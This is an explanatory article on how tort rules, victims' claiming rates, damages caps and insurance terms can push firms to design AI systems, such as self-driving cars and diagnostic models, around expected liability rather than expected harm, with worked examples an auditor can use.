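# How liability and insurance costs shape what deployed AI systems optimize

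## How lawsuits and insurance premiums reach a machine's decisions

Companies use artificial intelligence to drive cars, read medical scans, screen job applicants, price loans and handle insurance claims. When one of these systems makes a mistake, the company sometimes bears the loss by paying damages, a settlement or a higher insurance premium the next year. Often the injured person bears it instead, because they never learn what went wrong, cannot prove it, or have no legal claim. A company that watches its costs has good reason to prevent the losses it pays for and less reason to prevent the rest. Finding out whether that pressure has changed what a particular system does requires evidence about that system, along with some law and economics.

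### The rules that decide who pays

Most claims for physical injury fall under tort law, which lets a person harmed by a civil wrong claim money from whoever is legally responsible. Claims of discrimination in hiring, lending or housing rest mainly on separate statutes, but they can also lead to a payment.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so a driver who took reasonable care and still hit someone owes nothing. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. The choice of rule affects how much a firm does as well as how carefully it does it. Courts judging negligence look closely at how someone drove but rarely at how many miles they drove, so a negligence rule gives a fleet operator little reason to run fewer cars. Schlanger (2006), in *Second Best Damage Action Deterrence*, takes this point from the economist Steven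 Shavell and notes that other scholars think negligence law covers activity levels more often than Shavell allowed.

The victim's own conduct also affects how much they can recover. Under contributory negligence, an old rule that a few American states keep, any fault by the victim defeats the claim. Most states have moved to comparative fault, which reduces compensation by the victim's share of the blame. In many of these states, a victim who bears more than about half the blame recovers nothing.

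Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm caused by a defective product. The defect may be a fault in a single unit, a flaw in the design, or a missing warning. Every copy of a program is normally the same, so disputes about software tend to be about design. In design cases, courts often weigh a product's risks against the cost of a safer alternative, much as they do in negligence. Scholars disagree about whether autonomous machines need entirely new rules. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that they do not, and that courts can settle fault by letting the robot "speak for itself".

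Few claims reach a verdict. In a settlement, the defendant pays an agreed sum and the claimant drops the case, usually with no finding about who was at fault. The sum depends on what each side expects a jury to decide and on what a trial would cost, so a firm that settles is responding to predicted verdicts.

In return for a premium, a liability insurer pays damages and usually the cost of defending the claim. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price. The firm pays the first part of each loss, called the retention, and exclusions remove some kinds of loss from the policy. Insurance can weaken the firm's incentive to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. *Operationalizing Deterrence* (Schlanger, 2008) describes how insurers counter this. They can raise a customer's premium after claims (experience rating), or refuse cover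 until the customer takes precautions, as a fire insurer may do with a building that has no sprinklers. If the insurer prices by broad group instead, a firm's own record has less effect on its premium.

### The Hand test, and whose loss goes into it

"Reasonable care" is vague. The federal appeals judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, gave it a formula. In January 1944 a tug was moving barges in New York Harbor when a row of six broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but the attendant who should have been aboard had left 21 hours before the barges broke away, so nobody knew she was leaking. Had the barge's owner been careless in leaving her unattended? Hand made the answer depend on the probability *P* that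 a barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. A precaution is due when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The court used the formula, now the best-known test of an injurer's negligence, to rule on a victim's share of the fault. It put no numbers into the formula. It held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbor, and it made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

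The right-hand side of the inequality is expected harm, the probability of an injury multiplied by the loss to everyone who suffers it. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, argues that a profit-maximizing firm will instead use its expected liability, the part of that loss it expects to pay. As an invented example, suppose an extra camera costs $400 per car and would prevent a $5 million injury in one car out of 10,000. Expected harm without the camera is $500 per car, so the Hand test requires it. But if the firm expects to pay only $300 of that $500, because some victims will not claim and some claims will fail, it would lose $100 per car by installing the camera.

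A firm can pay much less than the total harm it causes and still choose well among designs, provided that each extra dollar of harm from a worse design adds a dollar to its expected payments. Schlanger, drawing on the legal scholar Richard Craswell, points out that a firm compares designs with each other, so its choice depends on how those payments change from one design to the next.

Casey takes the underlying idea from Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who advised readers in 1897 to look at the law as a "bad man" would. This man doesn't care about ethical rules, but he cares a good deal about avoiding fines, damages and jail. Holmes used him to separate what the law requires from what morality requires. Casey also uses him to predict how companies will design robots.

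The main illustration is a traffic accident in which five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars. An autonomous vehicle cannot stop in time, and can either hit all five or swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. Under strict liability, the firm pays for anyone the car injures, so it is cheaper to program the car to swerve, because one claim costs less than five. Under contributory negligence, the people and possible injuries are the same, but the teenagers' carelessness defeats their claims while the passenger can still recover damages, so it is cheaper to program the car to drive straight on.

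Casey covers only those two rules, but the same arithmetic works for the comparative fault rules that most states apply. Let *D* be the damages for one injured person, and suppose that all six people would be hurt equally badly and that a jury would put 60% of the blame on the teenagers.

| Rule | Cost of hitting the five | Cost of swerving | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, victims' fault ignored | 5*D* | *D* | Swerve |
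| Contributory negligence | 0 | *D* | Drive on |
| Comparative fault, no cut-off | 2*D* | *D* | Swerve |
| Comparative fault, no claim above 50% blame | 0 | *D* | Drive on |

The cheaper choice changes at the statute's cut-off if there is one, and otherwise only when the teenagers' share of the blame passes 80%. A small difference between two states' statutes can therefore reverse which choice is cheaper.

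None of this settles which choice is right. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls the ethics behind adding up losses across people controversial and proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with whoever bears the highest burden and whoever faces the highest expected loss. Expected harm is still a useful measure for an audit because it counts every victim, including those who can't sue.

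Casey concedes that the example is oversimplified and lists in a footnote what it omits, including insurance intermediaries, information costs, conflicts of interest inside firms, technical limits, consumer psychology, media backlash and uncertainty about what courts and regulators will do. Casey then dismisses the list by quoting Schlanger to the effect that such caveats matter only at the edges. The quotation omits Schlanger's qualification that damage actions make organizations bear the cost of many harms "to some degree at least". Two years later, in *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) gave the omitted factors much more weight. They wrote that if buyers learned that a car would sacrifice its driver to save a pedestrian, the lost sales might "swamp" the cost of liability.

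### Where legal cost can enter a system

An auditor needs to know where to look. Legal cost can enter at six points, some of them well outside the model itself.

- The training loss is the error score that a learning algorithm reduces as it adjusts a model. Developers can make some errors count more than others, and the weights can follow payouts instead of injuries.
- The decision threshold is the score above which a system raises an alarm, approves or refuses. A firm that expects lawsuits over missed tumors and none over needless biopsies has a reason to set it low.
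- A hard constraint forbids an action regardless of its benefits.
- The default is what a system does unless a user or operator changes it. Leaving a risky setting for the user to switch on may shift part of the blame to the user.
- The firm chooses where to deploy the system, and for whom. It can stay out of a state, a hospital department or a group of customers where claims run high.
- The firm decides what the system records, and so what evidence will exist after an accident.

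The difference between a constraint and a weight matters most in driving software. Lemley and Casey explain it with a red light. A programmer can write a rule that the car never enters the intersection on red, which works like a court's injunction. Alternatively, the programmer can assign a cost to running the light, based on a small chance of a modest fine and a somewhat higher chance of a crash, and let the software weigh that cost against the time saved. Lemley and Casey expect the second method to dominate, because absolute rules need exceptions that nobody can list in advance, such as running the light to escape an oncoming truck.

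Effects on deployment and record-keeping are easier to overlook because they don't show up in a model's accuracy figures. Schlanger's 2006 article explains how both can arise. Firms facing lawsuits shift toward precautions they can prove in court and toward harms that victims cannot prove or that the law does not recognize. A doctor may order an electrocardiogram partly because it leaves a better record than a careful examination. A doctor may also turn away high-risk patients, because malpractice law governs the quality of treatment but, with some exceptions, not the decision to accept a patient. Either response may help or harm patients. The article also describes a worry that firms will avoid safety research whose results could bring new claims. The evidence on hospitals is more reassuring. Schwartz's article in the *New York University Law Review* draws on a national survey of healthcare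 professionals and 35 interviews with hospital staff responsible for risk and safety. It concludes that malpractice suits were not significantly compromising efforts to be open about errors.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The idea that liability shapes AI has a strong and a weak version, which need different evidence. In the strong version, developers write expected liability into the objective, so a number in the code represents what a given victim would cost. In the weak version, engineers may never think about lawsuits, but designs that cost less in claims survive because the company revises or withdraws features that generate claims and keeps the rest.

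Casey predicts the strong version and expects it to become more common as the technology allows. The evidence offered for it in 2017 was thin. The first piece was robotics scholar Noah Goodall's description of software that multiplies the likelihood of each outcome by its cost or benefit and adds up the results. This calculation resembles the Hand test, but nothing in the description shows that the costs were legal ones. The second was the speed limit built into Tesla's Autopilot, which a firm might adopt for reasons other than legal costs.

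There are also good reasons to doubt that many firms write liability costs into their software. Software optimizes whatever quantity its programmers specify, and Lemley and Casey observe that for many systems this quantity is not money. A parole model may minimize repeat offenses, and a car may minimize travel time subject to safety limits. Machine learning engineers are rarely economists, and they may resent the legal department's interference or see no reason to consider the law at all. A firm may also guess wrongly about who will end up paying. Finally, jurors have reacted with horror to company memos that weighed lives against business considerations, so a well-advised company has reason to keep a written price on injuries out of its code.

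The strong version also faces an objection from legal theory. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) discusses AI agents that face sanctions of their own, such as deactivation or loss of assets. Kolt argues that a developer who thinks like Holmes's bad man, who cares about the law only for its consequences to him, may not want to build in penalties that could lose it business. As an alternative, Kolt considers an agent that treats legal rules as binding whatever the penalty. Whether anyone can build one reliably is an open question.

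The weak version can hold even if no line of code mentions damages. Schlanger's 2008 article on hospitals, a large retailer, and jails and prisons describes how frequent lawsuits can lead an organization to collect and analyze data on claims, hire specialists to reduce payouts, adopt standard procedures, and keep managers aware of what claims cost. Any of these changes can alter a product. A code review that finds no mention of damages is therefore evidence against the strong version, but almost no evidence either way about the weak one. An auditor has to test the weak version against the history of design changes, claims and premiums.

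Even the weak version does not always hold, because a difference in legal damages does not always change behavior. Wrongful death statutes limit damages, and judges and scholars have noted that killing a victim could cost a defendant less than maiming one. Schlanger thinks it implausible that defendants act on this. The conditions that cause accidental deaths probably cause more injuries as well, and a death can lead to other claims that the statutes do not limit.

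### Other explanations for the same design

A design that saves the firm money in claims may exist for some other reason. The main alternatives are regulation, reputation, customer demand, the engineers' own ethics and technical limits. Nearly all of these could help explain an episode that Casey recounts. In October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive, Christoph von Hugo, implied that the company's future autonomous cars would save their occupants even at the expense of pedestrians. Liability could explain such a policy, since a passenger usually has a claim and a careless pedestrian may not. Customer demand could too, because passengers buy the cars. Von Hugo's stated reason was that if the one thing you know for sure is that you can prevent one death, you prevent that one. An engineer's conscience might lead to the same view. Mercedes then acted to protect its reputation. Within days of the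 press coverage, it said that von Hugo had been misquoted and promised the highest possible safety for all road users.

Of the other explanations for a system's behavior, regulation is the hardest to separate from liability, because breaking a safety rule often helps a claimant prove negligence. Autopilot's speed cap, for example, keeps the driver within traffic law and also removes an argument a plaintiff's lawyer would use.

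The competing explanations for a design choice imply different patterns. A design that follows a regulation should match its text and change when the text changes. Customer demand and reputation mainly affect features that buyers and journalists can see, so they are poor explanations for a parameter inside a planner. Ethical engineers would give the same weight to a victim who cannot sue as to one who can. A technical limit should ease as sensors and models improve. Legal cost becomes the most likely explanation when a design follows something that matters to a claims department and hardly anyone else, such as a state's cap on damages, and changes when that does.

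## Work out what each error costs the firm

Before looking for a design that follows legal cost, an auditor needs an estimate of that cost for each kind of error and each kind of victim. Expected liability combines three probabilities with two dollar amounts:

expected liability = P(injury) × P(claim given injury) × [P(payment given claim) × payment + defense cost]

P(injury) is the chance that the error hurts someone. The brackets contain the average cost of a claim, which is the payment, reduced to reflect the chance that the claimant gets nothing, plus the cost of lawyers and expert witnesses. An American firm generally pays for those even when it wins. The formula gives the total before any insurer pays its share.

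The liability ratio is expected liability divided by expected harm. At a ratio of 1 the firm bears the whole loss, and at 0.1 it bears a tenth. The chance of injury appears in both quantities and cancels out, so an auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing how often the system makes the error.

In this illustrative example, the same error costs two people $1 million each.

| | Person A | Person B |
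|---|---|---|
| Loss | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of a claim | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a claim leads to payment | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Payment | $1,500,000 | $400,000 |
| Defense cost per claim | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected liability once the injury happens | $300,000 | $13,000 |
| Liability ratio | 0.3 | 0.013 |

Suppose the injury is certain to happen unless the firm buys a $50,000 precaution that would definitely prevent it. The precaution is worth buying to protect either person, because it prevents a loss 20 times its price. But it saves the firm money only when the person at risk is A. A firm that considered only expected liability would accept 23 injuries to people like B to avoid one injury to someone like A.

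Most of that gap comes from the difference in how often A and B claim. If B had A's damages and A's chance of payment but still claimed only 5% of the time, the firm would expect to pay $50,000, the same as the price of the precaution. If B claimed as often as A and nothing else changed, the firm would expect to pay $78,000, so the precaution would save it money.

### Most injured people never claim

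A firm's claims file cannot show how many injured people never filed a claim. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, where researchers can read the records of patients who never complained. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) reports results from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, in which researchers reviewed about 31,000 records from a random sample of patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984 and matched them with statewide data on malpractice claims. They found 280 patients injured by negligent care, of whom eight had filed a claim (1.5% after weighting).

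Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, did similar work in two states with less litigation. Nurses screened 14,700 hospital records from 1992, and doctors then judged whether treatment had caused an injury and whether the care had been negligent. They found 161 negligent injuries. Eighteen patients had made a claim, but the reviewers judged that only four of them had suffered a negligent injury and that ten had suffered no injury from treatment. The researchers estimated that 2.5% of negligent injuries lead to a claim, or 3.8% of serious ones. Because there were so few matching claims, the 2.5% estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 4.9%.

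An auditor shouldn't estimate the share of negligent injuries that lead to claims by dividing claims by injuries. Colorado had one malpractice claim for every 6.7 negligent injuries, a ratio of 15%, but if the matched sample is a guide, most of those claims came from patients who had received acceptable care.

The next factor is the chance that a claim is paid. In the same study, 144 of the 256 Coloradans who made a claim over treatment in 1992 received money, or 56%. The Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group, quotes research in which patients won 21% of verdicts and received payment in 61% of claims resolved out of court. About 15% of the claims went to a verdict, so the overall payment rate was about 55%.

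Suppose a negligent injury causes a $1 million loss, a successful claimant recovers all of it, and defense costs $100,000. At a claiming rate of 2.5%, the expected liability is about $17,000 and the liability ratio is 0.017. At the 15% rate, the expected liability is about $99,000, but that includes claims that had nothing to do with negligence. A hospital deciding whether to prevent a negligent error should use the smaller amount, unless the same precaution would also discourage unfounded claims.

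For accidents in general, researchers have relied on surveys. In 1989, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, interviewed people about injuries from the previous year. *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis et al., 1991) reports that only 19% of the injured considered a liability claim. *Chairs, Stairs, and Automobiles* (Engel, 2018) draws on that survey and later research, and estimates that nine in ten injured Americans make no claim against whoever hurt them and that 2% to 3% sue. The RAND survey has gaps that matter for an audit, because it left out deaths, injuries that put someone in an institution, and harm from medicines (Hensler, 2012, *RAND Survey of Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States*).

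RAND later asked a new sample about 2017 and included illnesses as well as injuries. Bublick (2025) summarizes the results in a review for *Jotwell*. Of people with a significant injury or illness, 26% blamed someone else, 7% sought compensation and 2% sued. Many illnesses are nobody's fault, so these percentages probably understate how often people claim after a wrongful injury. About 27% of those who blamed someone sought compensation, as did 93% of those who also called the harm extremely serious. Bublick also points out that 2% of tens of millions of harms is still a lot of lawsuits.

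A firm's liability therefore depends heavily on whether victims see anyone to blame. Engel gives the example of stairs, on which between one and two million Americans are hurt each year. Engineers have shown that wider treads and lower, more even steps would prevent many of the falls. But people who fall usually blame their own clumsiness, because they don't know that someone chose a riskier design. Many AI errors are similar. A patient whose scan a system wrongly cleared may blame the disease for the late diagnosis, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications. A pedestrian hit by a car, however, knows what happened. Hensler and colleagues found that victims of motor vehicle accidents used the tort system more than other injured people, partly because they were more likely to blame someone else. Other things being equal, an auditor should expect a higher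 liability ratio for a driving system's crashes than for a medical system's missed diagnoses.

### Which victims claim

An average claiming rate can hide large differences between victims. In *Do the poor sue more?*, Burstin, Johnson and colleagues (1993) compared each of the 51 patients in the New York hospital sample who had filed claims with five patients who had not. They matched claimants injured by treatment with other injured patients, and uninjured claimants with other uninjured patients. Poor patients had a fifth of other patients' odds of having claimed, and uninsured patients had a tenth. Among the injured, elderly patients also had about a fifth of the odds. Race and sex made no independent difference. The margins of error are wide. The claims also come from the same New York records that Localio and colleagues used, so the two studies do not confirm each other.

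Studdert and colleagues studied the same question in Colorado by comparing 109 patients who had suffered a negligent injury but had not claimed with the 256 people who had claimed. The non-claimants were 19 years older on average. After adjusting for other characteristics, patients aged 75 or over had seven times the odds of being non-claimants, compared with patients aged 18 to 44. The odds were about three and a half times as high for patients on Medicare (public insurance mainly for older people) or Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) as for the privately insured. Low income roughly doubled the odds, but that result was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the researchers had to estimate income from each patient's age and zip code.

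Newer evidence suggests the opposite. *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice* (2024) uses reports that lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx must file whenever they finish a contingency-fee case, even if the client got nothing and nobody went to court. Between 2003 and 2013, people in poorer New York City zip codes made more claims. Each extra $10,000 in median household income was associated with 0.335 fewer claims per 1,000 residents, against an average of 3.55. The difference came mainly from small claims and almost disappeared for recoveries above $100,000. Areas with more Black and Hispanic residents also had more claims, again mostly small ones, while areas with more Asian residents had fewer. The article reports that poorer people made more claims even in medical malpractice, contrary to the two hospital studies.

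The New York figures, however, count claims per resident, while expected liability depends on claims per injury. Poorer people are injured more often, as the article argues. If a poor district has twice as many serious injuries per resident as a rich one but the same number of claims per resident, an injury in the poor district is half as likely to produce a claim. Adjusting for traffic injuries roughly halved the link between income and claims, but the adjustment is shaky because districts with more traffic injuries unexpectedly had slightly fewer claims. Counting only recoveries above $100,000 biases the figures in the opposite direction, because a low-paid worker may recover less than that for an injury that would bring a well-paid worker more.

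Two other sources cast doubt on a general income gap. Bublick reports that RAND's newer survey found no correlation between income and contacting or hiring a lawyer. *Injury, Liability, and the Decision to File a Medical Malpractice Claim*, a study of families with injured children, found that family income had no effect on claiming. Severe injuries and apparent negligence both made a claim more likely.

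It is well established that very few people claim after medical negligence, and both hospital studies found that elderly patients claimed less. Whether poor people claim less is still uncertain, and the answer may differ between hospital and road injuries. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio with and without an income gap instead of assuming that poor victims rarely claim, then check whether the firm's own records, matched with independent injury data, support either version.

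### How damages follow income

The next factor is the size of the payment. Compensation for an injury usually consists mainly of economic damages, which cover medical bills and lost earnings, and noneconomic damages, which cover pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment. Because people's earnings differ, the same injury can cost far more for one person than for another. Over 35 years, someone who can never work again loses $3.5 million if they earned $100,000 a year and $1.4 million if they earned $40,000, before any adjustment for raises or interest. A retired person may have no lost earnings.

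A child or a student has no earnings record, so an expert witness has to predict future earnings from statistical tables. Some tables give separate averages by race and sex. Unless the state forbids using them, they can carry existing gaps in pay and employment into the award, so the predicted loss can be smaller for a girl than for a boy with the same injury.

Many states also cap noneconomic damages, especially in malpractice cases. A cap tends to take a larger share of the damages from people with low earnings, because it doesn't limit economic damages such as lost earnings. Suppose a worker and a retired person each have $100,000 in medical bills and would each receive $1 million for pain and suffering, and the worker also has $1.4 million in lost earnings. A cap could reduce only the $1 million, which is 40% of the worker's total damages and about 91% of the retired person's.

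| | Worker | Retired person |
|---|---|---|
| Award without a cap | $2,500,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Award with a $250,000 cap on pain and suffering | $1,750,000 | $350,000 |
| Reduction | 30% | 68% |

Injuring the retired person costs the firm 44% as much as injuring the worker without the cap and 20% as much with it, though the cap doesn't change either person's injury.

Medical bills also affect what insurers pay. The Insurance Research Council's *Auto Injury Insurance Claims*, an insurer-funded study, found that bodily injury claimants received an average of $2.00 for each dollar of medical bills. The ratio rose from $1.80 in early 2018 to more than $2.30 by the middle of 2022, so an old payment figure can be misleading. If settlements rise with medical bills, a victim who cannot afford much treatment will tend to receive less for an equally bad injury.

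### Why lawyers decline some claims

Damages also affect whether anyone brings a claim. Most people cannot afford to pay a lawyer by the hour. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of the recovery and gets nothing if the claim fails. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) found in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* that the fee was almost always one-third of the net recovery, the most the law allows.

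A lawyer who represented A in the example above could expect a fee of $300,000 before expenses, which is a third of $1.5 million multiplied by the 0.6 chance of payment. The expected fee for B would be about $53,000. If each case took $100,000 of the lawyer's time, the lawyer would accept A and turn B away. B's low damages therefore reduce both the chance of a claim and the payment, so an auditor who changes one of these factors in the formula should reconsider the other.

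Studdert and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why old and poor patients often don't sue. Older people usually have less income to lose, and a shorter life expectancy limits their awards further. Some may not realize that treatment harmed them. Federal rules also kept legal aid lawyers, often the only lawyers in poor neighborhoods, from taking most malpractice cases. Lawyers seem to have become more likely to refuse cases since then. In RAND's newer survey, they turned away 53% of the people who approached them, more than twice the rate 30 years earlier. They usually refused because the case would cost too much or was unlikely to succeed.

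Lawyers do take small cases. In the New York City data behind *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice*, about 64% of claims yielded $20,000 or less, including those that yielded nothing, and 81% yielded some money. Frequent settlements and low expenses help explain why these cases are worth taking. Helland and colleagues found that about 84% of cases settled and that the median case had expenses, apart from the lawyer's fee, of only 3% of the recovery. A claim that a driving system or a diagnostic model has a defective design is likely to cost much more, since the lawyer needs software experts and access to the firm's records. A claim worth bringing after an ordinary collision may therefore be too small to bring against an AI developer.

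### Class actions, punitive damages and juries

Class actions can make small losses expensive for a firm by combining many people's similar claims into one lawsuit. If software overcharges 100,000 customers by $200 each, hardly any will hire a lawyer to sue on their own, so the firm's expected liability is close to zero. A class action turns the same error into a $20 million claim that many lawyers would take. AI systems are good targets because one faulty rule can treat thousands of people in the same way. But courts are less willing to combine physical injury claims, where causes and losses differ from person to person, and a contract that requires individual arbitration may block a class action.

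Punitive damages are another reason a firm may pay more than its victim lost. Courts award them, on top of compensation, to punish especially bad conduct. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, predict that these awards will be larger and more frequent for self-driving cars than for ordinary ones. They expect jurors to be harsh on an exotic technology that hurts people after its makers promised greater safety. Secrecy and hindsight could hurt the manufacturer's case, while evidence that the car met recognized standards could help it.

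Marchant and Bazzi also expect manufacturers to face claims over crashes that someone else caused. A self-driving car can sense more than a person can, so a lawyer can nearly always argue that the car should have avoided the collision. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. A human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's laser sensor had reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. Uber quickly settled with her relatives.

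In the other case, a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, collided with a self-driving General Motors car in San Francisco in December 2017. The police blamed only Nilsson in their report, but General Motors still settled. It may have feared a jury, as Marchant and Bazzi suggest, but neither side disclosed the amount, so it may instead have settled to avoid legal costs. A company that expects to spend $100,000 on its defense saves money by settling for less, even if it is sure to win.

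The prediction about harsh juries is based on legal doctrine and research on how jurors think, not on an experiment with self-driving cars. *Verdicts on trial*, a survey by the reinsurer Swiss Re, gave participants realistic cases with unclear fault and found that the severity of the injury influenced verdicts more than the size of the company did. Because the survey compared large and small companies, it doesn't show whether jurors treat a machine more harshly than a human driver. An auditor can allow for this uncertainty by testing a range of payments.

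If juries doubled the payments in the original example, the firm's expected liability would rise from $300,000 to $570,000 for A, but only from $13,000 to $21,000 for B. The $50,000 precaution would still cost the firm more than it saved for B, who is unlikely to claim.

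## Read the insurance terms

Expected liability leaves out insurance. A firm with full insurance and a flat premium would save nothing by preventing a claim this year, because the insurer would have paid it. Any saving depends on the policy's terms, so an auditor should ask for the policy, its endorsements (amendments that add or remove cover), the application form and the insurer's pricing worksheet, and compare their dates with those of the system's design changes.

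### The unit of exposure

A premium is usually a price per unit multiplied by a number of units, such as miles, days or dollars of revenue. A firm can therefore pay less by reducing the number of units, even if its system gets no safer.

Insurers are still trying out different units for pricing AI cover. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that the Chinese insurer CPIC sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month. Pricing by the mile gives a fleet operator a reason to drive less, which negligence law rarely does. A robot insured by the day costs the same to insure even if it sits idle all afternoon.

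The American insurer Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when they engage Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance software that steers and brakes but requires a human to supervise and remain the driver. The discount gives owners a reason to use the software and makes it easier for Tesla to sell. The discount reduces harm only if driving with the supervised software is safer than the owner driving without it on the roads where the discount persuades people to use it.

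Insurers sometimes set premiums using units that don't depend on the system. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers base most cyber insurance premiums on a customer's revenue or industry because they cannot measure the customer's security well. Companies that invested in better security often got no discount. A vendor of hiring software insured on similar terms would not lower its premium by making fewer errors.

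### How much a fleet's own record counts

Experience rating is hard to apply to a new fleet, because its record is short and a lucky year can look like a safe design. Actuaries deal with this by credibility weighting:

estimated rate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × benchmark rate

The weight *Z* lies between 0 and 1 and equals *w* / (*w* + *K*), where *w* is the amount of experience, measured, for example, in millions of miles. *K* is large when results vary mostly by chance and small when the fleets or cities really differ.

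*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied the method to 648 crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis in four American cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The benchmark was the four-city average of 5.59 crashes per million miles. An insurer that covers no comparable fleet could use human drivers' crash rate instead.

| City | Miles (millions) | Own crash rate | *Z* | Blended rate |
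|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.62 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.37 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.72 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.29 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

Austin's blended rate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1. That is about 9% above the average, while Austin's own rate was 82% above it. The weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles, so a city would need that many miles before its own record counted for half of its rate. Jang estimated the mileages by splitting Waymo's published total according to each city's share of all Waymo's past miles. This probably understates recent driving in a newer market such as Austin and so overstates the crash rate there.

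The weight also determines how much the firm gains from a safer system. Suppose an insurer uses human drivers as a fixed benchmark, and better braking software would prevent $100,000 of claims a year in each city. Once the improved record has replaced the old one, the premium falls by $45,500 in Phoenix but by only $11,500 in Austin. At $30,000 a year per city, the software prevents more loss than it costs in both places, but it saves the firm money only in Phoenix.

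With Jang's benchmark, Waymo would keep more of the saving, because fewer crashes in Austin would also lower the average the insurer applies to the other three cities. If one insurer priced all four cities this way and every crash cost the same, preventing $100,000 of claims in Austin would cut Waymo's total premium by about $73,000. An auditor who knows the weight but not the benchmark could therefore badly underestimate the incentive.

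The incentive a premium creates also depends on which events the insurer counts. Jang used crash reports, which operators must file with the federal road safety agency regardless of fault. Their rate is more than ten times that of liability claims in Waymo's insurance record. A premium based on all crashes would reward a fleet for avoiding collisions that other drivers cause. Jang advises insurers to use claims instead, because those are what they pay. That is sound pricing, but it brings back the gap between expected liability and expected harm.

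When a fleet enters a new city, it has no local miles, so *Z* is zero and an insurer using the standard method charges the average. Jang proposes giving more weight to similar cities, using a model that compares road layout, population, land use and past crashes. The model matches Boston most closely with San Francisco, and Denver with Austin. For Boston, it predicts 1.18 crashes per million miles before the first trip, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.28. A first million miles without a crash would cut the estimate to 0.55, while three crashes would raise it to 2.19. If insurers set premiums this way, an operator would gain a lot from an unusually cautious launch.

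Those forecasts are not yet reliable enough to use as prices. The predictions for Boston, Denver and Miami are all far below 2.90, the lowest rate in any city where Waymo already had a record, probably because they leave out the effect of the software version that accounts for about 99% of the crash reports. Including that effect would multiply the predictions by about six and put Boston close to San Francisco. In Jang's tests, matching similar cities predicted the rate in a city left out of the data no better than treating all cities as interchangeable, and simulations suggested that a reliable comparison would need about twelve cities. Allianz Partners, which PYMNTS reports will insure Waymo's launches in London and Munich, will have even less evidence to work from.

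Software updates cause a similar problem. Each release can change how the car drives, so the old record may not describe the new risk. If the insurer waits for new miles before it changes the price, the firm pays for a safety fix well before it gets the discount.

### When the premium follows a score

An insurer can monitor how a customer drives instead of waiting for crashes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of American drivers by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman. Safer drivers tended to volunteer for monitoring in return for a possible discount, and they became 30% safer still once monitored.

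Tesla, which sells car insurance as well as cars, sets many customers' premiums using a Safety Score calculated from the car's own driving data. This gives drivers a reason to raise their scores, which they can sometimes do without driving more safely. If a score counts hard braking, for example, a driver can improve it by leaving more space behind the car ahead, which prevents crashes, but can also protect it by running a light that has just turned red instead of stopping sharply. An auditor could check whether drivers became safer by comparing scores and claims from before and after the score began to affect the price. If scores rose and claims stayed the same, drivers probably learned to improve the score without becoming safer.

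If an insurer based a self-driving fleet's premiums on how often its cars brake hard, engineers would have a reason to make the software brake more gently, including in the few cases where only hard braking would save a pedestrian.

### The retention and the limit

Suppose a policy has a retention of $250,000 per claim and a limit of $5 million above that.

| Loss | Firm pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
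| 20 claims of $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| One claim of $1 million | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| One claim of $8 million | $3,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

The first two rows involve the same total loss, but the firm has four times as much to gain from preventing the small claims. Until the insurer raises the premium, a retention steers engineers toward fixing frequent small errors rather than rare severe ones. The firm also pays for losses above the limit, but only until it runs out of money. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay its debts. The part of a loss that such a firm could never pay gives it no reason to change its design. A limit may reveal little about the firm's own view of its risk, because many states set a minimum for autonomous vehicles, from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California.

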